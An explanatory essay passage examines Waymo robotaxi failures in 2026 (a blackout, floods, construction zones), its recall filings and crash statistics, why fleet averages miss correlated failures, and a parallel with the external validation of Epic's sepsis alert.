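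The exercise should also have included Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed those delays to the same surge in requests, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. So the fallback for a stuck car failed at the same time as the system it was meant to back up. Koopman proposed mock disaster drills with city officials, and a drill in which they called the hotline during a simulated surge might well have exposed this problem.

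Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that a blackout was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Waymo evidently agreed, since it had designed for dark signals. A list of conditions that included dark signals but not the number of cars facing them at once would have looked complete without covering this failure.

Waymo has since reduced its cars' need for human help. A product director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars don't have to consult anyone at a junction where the traffic lights are out. This should scale better than hiring staff for a single outage. But it also removes a check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars choose safely without it. Of the 7,000 crossings,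 only those the cars made without confirmation provide direct evidence on this.

The remedy also works only if a message reaches the cars. An earthquake could cut the power, the mobile network and the roads at the same time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators had caused the problem by requiring one. If he is right, the strongest proof would be an exercise in which every car loses its connection and parks clear of the junctions.

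The next citywide disruption was the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and a message about dark signals does not help cars deal with holiday crowds. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the celebrations, and Lurie then asked for statewide standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

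### How many cars stopped

Outsiders still can't say how large the December failure was. Waymo's lawyer told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFist reports that he declined to say how many cars had stalled because of the delays, calling the number a trade secret. CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Local News Matters says that more than 1,500 vehicles became inoperable, more than Axios's estimate of the entire San Francisco fleet.

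The two counts may describe different things, since a car that parked on instruction was out of use but blocked nobody. Waymo published the number of successful crossings, 7,000, but not the number of attempts. If each stalled car counts as one failed crossing, the cars failed at fewer than 1% of dark signals using the count of 63, and at about 18% using the count of 1,500.

### From San Antonio to San Francisco in the rain

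The floods are better documented, because American law requires a company that recalls vehicles to report the reason to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | Crews pulled an empty car from high water in San Antonio | The recall filing does not mention this event |
| 20 April | A second empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which swept it away | Restricted driving on fast roads at risk of flooding, the same day |
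| 24 April | Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem | Decided to recall 3,791 vehicles |
| May | A car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta | Paused service in Atlanta |
| 18 November | At least five cars got stuck in San Francisco | Suspended Bay Area service after 11 a.m. |
| 23 November | Forecasters expected more storms | Suspended service at 4 a.m., ahead of the storms |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car in the 20 April incident detected a flood that it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and continued at reduced speed. It would have passed a test of flood detection alone, because the fault lay in how it responded to the flood. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports an earlier incident, 16 days before, that might have served as a warning, though the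 article doesn't say whether the cause was the same.

Waymo's first remedy changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, but did not change how the cars responded to water. This narrowed the operating envelope within hours, which is a good reason to have such controls ready. But the restriction works only if the company knows in advance where the water will be. After the Atlanta incident, which followed this interim remedy, Waymo had to stop its service there as well, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

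By 18 November, the interim restrictions had been in force for almost seven months. It is unclear whether Waymo had completed a permanent remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), described the remedy as still under development and demanded an amended report. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), in its account of the recall, mentioned the weather constraints and Waymo's statement that it was working on more software, but no finished repair.

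The San Francisco incidents were also largely a different failure, so the November storm doesn't show that the recalled defect had come back. The recall concerned cars that slowed on faster roads but didn't stop, whereas in San Francisco several cars stopped on flooded city streets and stayed there. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one passenger who sat at a flooded junction for half an hour until remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane.

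Flood tests need to include shallow water as well as deep. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Engineers who tested only impassable floods could approve a car that stops for any standing water and blocks traffic.

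Waymo monitored the November storm as it approached and reduced its fleet, Infobae reports, but suspended service only after videos of stuck cars were circulating. Downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain that day, close to its average for the whole of November. Five days later, Waymo suspended service before the next storms arrived. Suspending earlier was more cautious and kept stuck cars off the streets, but it also eliminated every trip.

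### A repair that did not hold

Construction zones are a harder case because the failure recurred after Waymo had finished its repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, and seven entering closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. In November, three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

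Waymo pointed out that the recent encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The repair may also have made such mistakes rarer, but outsiders can't judge that from the filing, which doesn't give the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly before and after June. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A convincing demonstration would use closures with layouts the engineers hadn't seen while writing the repair.

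### A strong average

These incidents occurred amid a large amount of ordinary driving. In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison covering more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

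Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. With 185 crashes, chance alone would move the 82% by only about three percentage points either way, so it can't explain the result. The main uncertainty is the figure of 1,026, an estimate that depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and hours that Waymo's cars drive, and on how many minor injuries human drivers never report.

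Waymo produced the comparison itself and has an interest in the outcome. But it links to its data and methods, so others can check the calculation, and the Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The newspaper also noted that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. A larger fleet drives more miles, so a city can have more crashes even while a passenger's risk per mile falls.

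There is less evidence about deaths. The announcement gives no separate figure for them, and the mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it matches American drivers. Waymo also kept updating its software throughout, so the miles were not all driven by the same system.

### Why the average missed the bad evenings

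Part of the explanation is that the comparison measures crashes and injuries in five cities. It therefore leaves out a car that blocks a fire engine without crashing, and the empty car that floodwater carried off in San Antonio, which is not one of the five. In these incidents, the service could fail its passengers and obstruct other people without anyone being hurt. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises similarly mixed findings from a CNN investigation, which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency services.

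An average would not show the bad evenings even if it did count stranded cars. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars operating every day of the year would log 365,000 car-days. If 1,000 of those end with a stranded car, the failure rate is 0.27%. If the failures are spread evenly, about three cars are stranded each day, and a couple of tow trucks can deal with them. If all 1,000 cars fail on the same evening, the annual rate is still 0.27%, but they block the city's junctions while fire engines are trying to get through.

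Waymo's cars run the same software and rely on the same remote staff, so a condition that makes one car fail can make nearby cars fail within minutes, whereas human drivers make mistakes on different days and for different reasons. The seven cars in the closed lanes on 18 May showed this on a small scale. Waymo's release criteria do include stranded cars, but a target of stranded cars per million miles doesn't distinguish between cars stranded one at a time and cars stranded together. It would be useful to add a limit on how many cars may be stuck in one city at once, tested under the worst shared condition that the engineers and the city's emergency planners can think of.

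### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

Hospitals encountered the problem of misleading averages earlier, with an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, an American supplier of electronic medical records, had provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

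Epic reported an AUC (the ranking score used for the flight-delay programs) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where guessing would score 0.5. In Michigan it was 0.63. At the cut-off the hospital chose, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one who did.

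An alert helps most when doctors haven't already acted, so the figure closest to the mission is even smaller. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic has since revised the model, so these results can't be used to judge the current version, but they clearly show that the supplier's figures did not carry over to a new site.

A hospital can find this out before any doctor sees an alert by using *silent testing*, the clinical form of parallel running, which hides the model's scores from staff until the hospital can compare them with the diagnoses. In Michigan, where about 7% of stays involved sepsis, 100 cases would have accumulated in roughly 1,430 stays, or about 12 days. If the model caught 33 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 25% to 43%. With less than two weeks of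 silent testing, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses, the hospital could have learned that the alert missed more than half of its sepsis patients.

But twelve days in June wouldn't show how the model performs during a winter with many respiratory infections. Silent testing also can't show how staff respond to alerts. Nurses who receive seven false alarms for every correct one may start ignoring them all, and the alert would then prevent even less harm than its detection rate suggests.

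### Evidence that the preparation itself works

Neither Waymo's crash record nor the blackout proves whether the company's release reviews work. Waymo applies the reviews to all its cars, so there is no unreviewed fleet for comparison. Its sensors, its choice of roads or the caution of its software might explain the low crash rate, rather than the reviews. The reviews may also have prevented other failures that nobody outside the company will hear of. The same question remains unresolved for the Year 2000 programme.

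Disclosure adds to the difficulty, since a company can choose whether to publicise its successes but must report certain defects by law. The most precise accounts of Waymo's failures, with dates and the board's decisions, come from the recall filings. There is no such filing for the blackout, and a central number remains secret. Smith asks the company to explain what happened in each incident, what it still doesn't know, what it will change, and when it has made the change. That last item would have shown whether Waymo had finished the flood repair by November.

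A company could collect better evidence by planting known faults in a trial release, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they catch. It could also record, before each release, how long it expects a car to wait for remote help in a citywide outage, then compare that prediction with the actual wait in the next one. If the predictions are repeatedly wrong, the reviews rest on a poor model of the service, whatever the crash rate.

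Hospitals are better placed to supply the missing comparison. Suppose 20 hospitals test a new sepsis alert silently and six decide not to switch it on. If those six keep the model running with its alerts hidden, they can count the false alarms their staff were spared and the sepsis cases an alert would have caught earlier. The testing programme was worthwhile at those hospitals only if the benefit of avoiding the false alarms was greater than the harm of catching those cases later.
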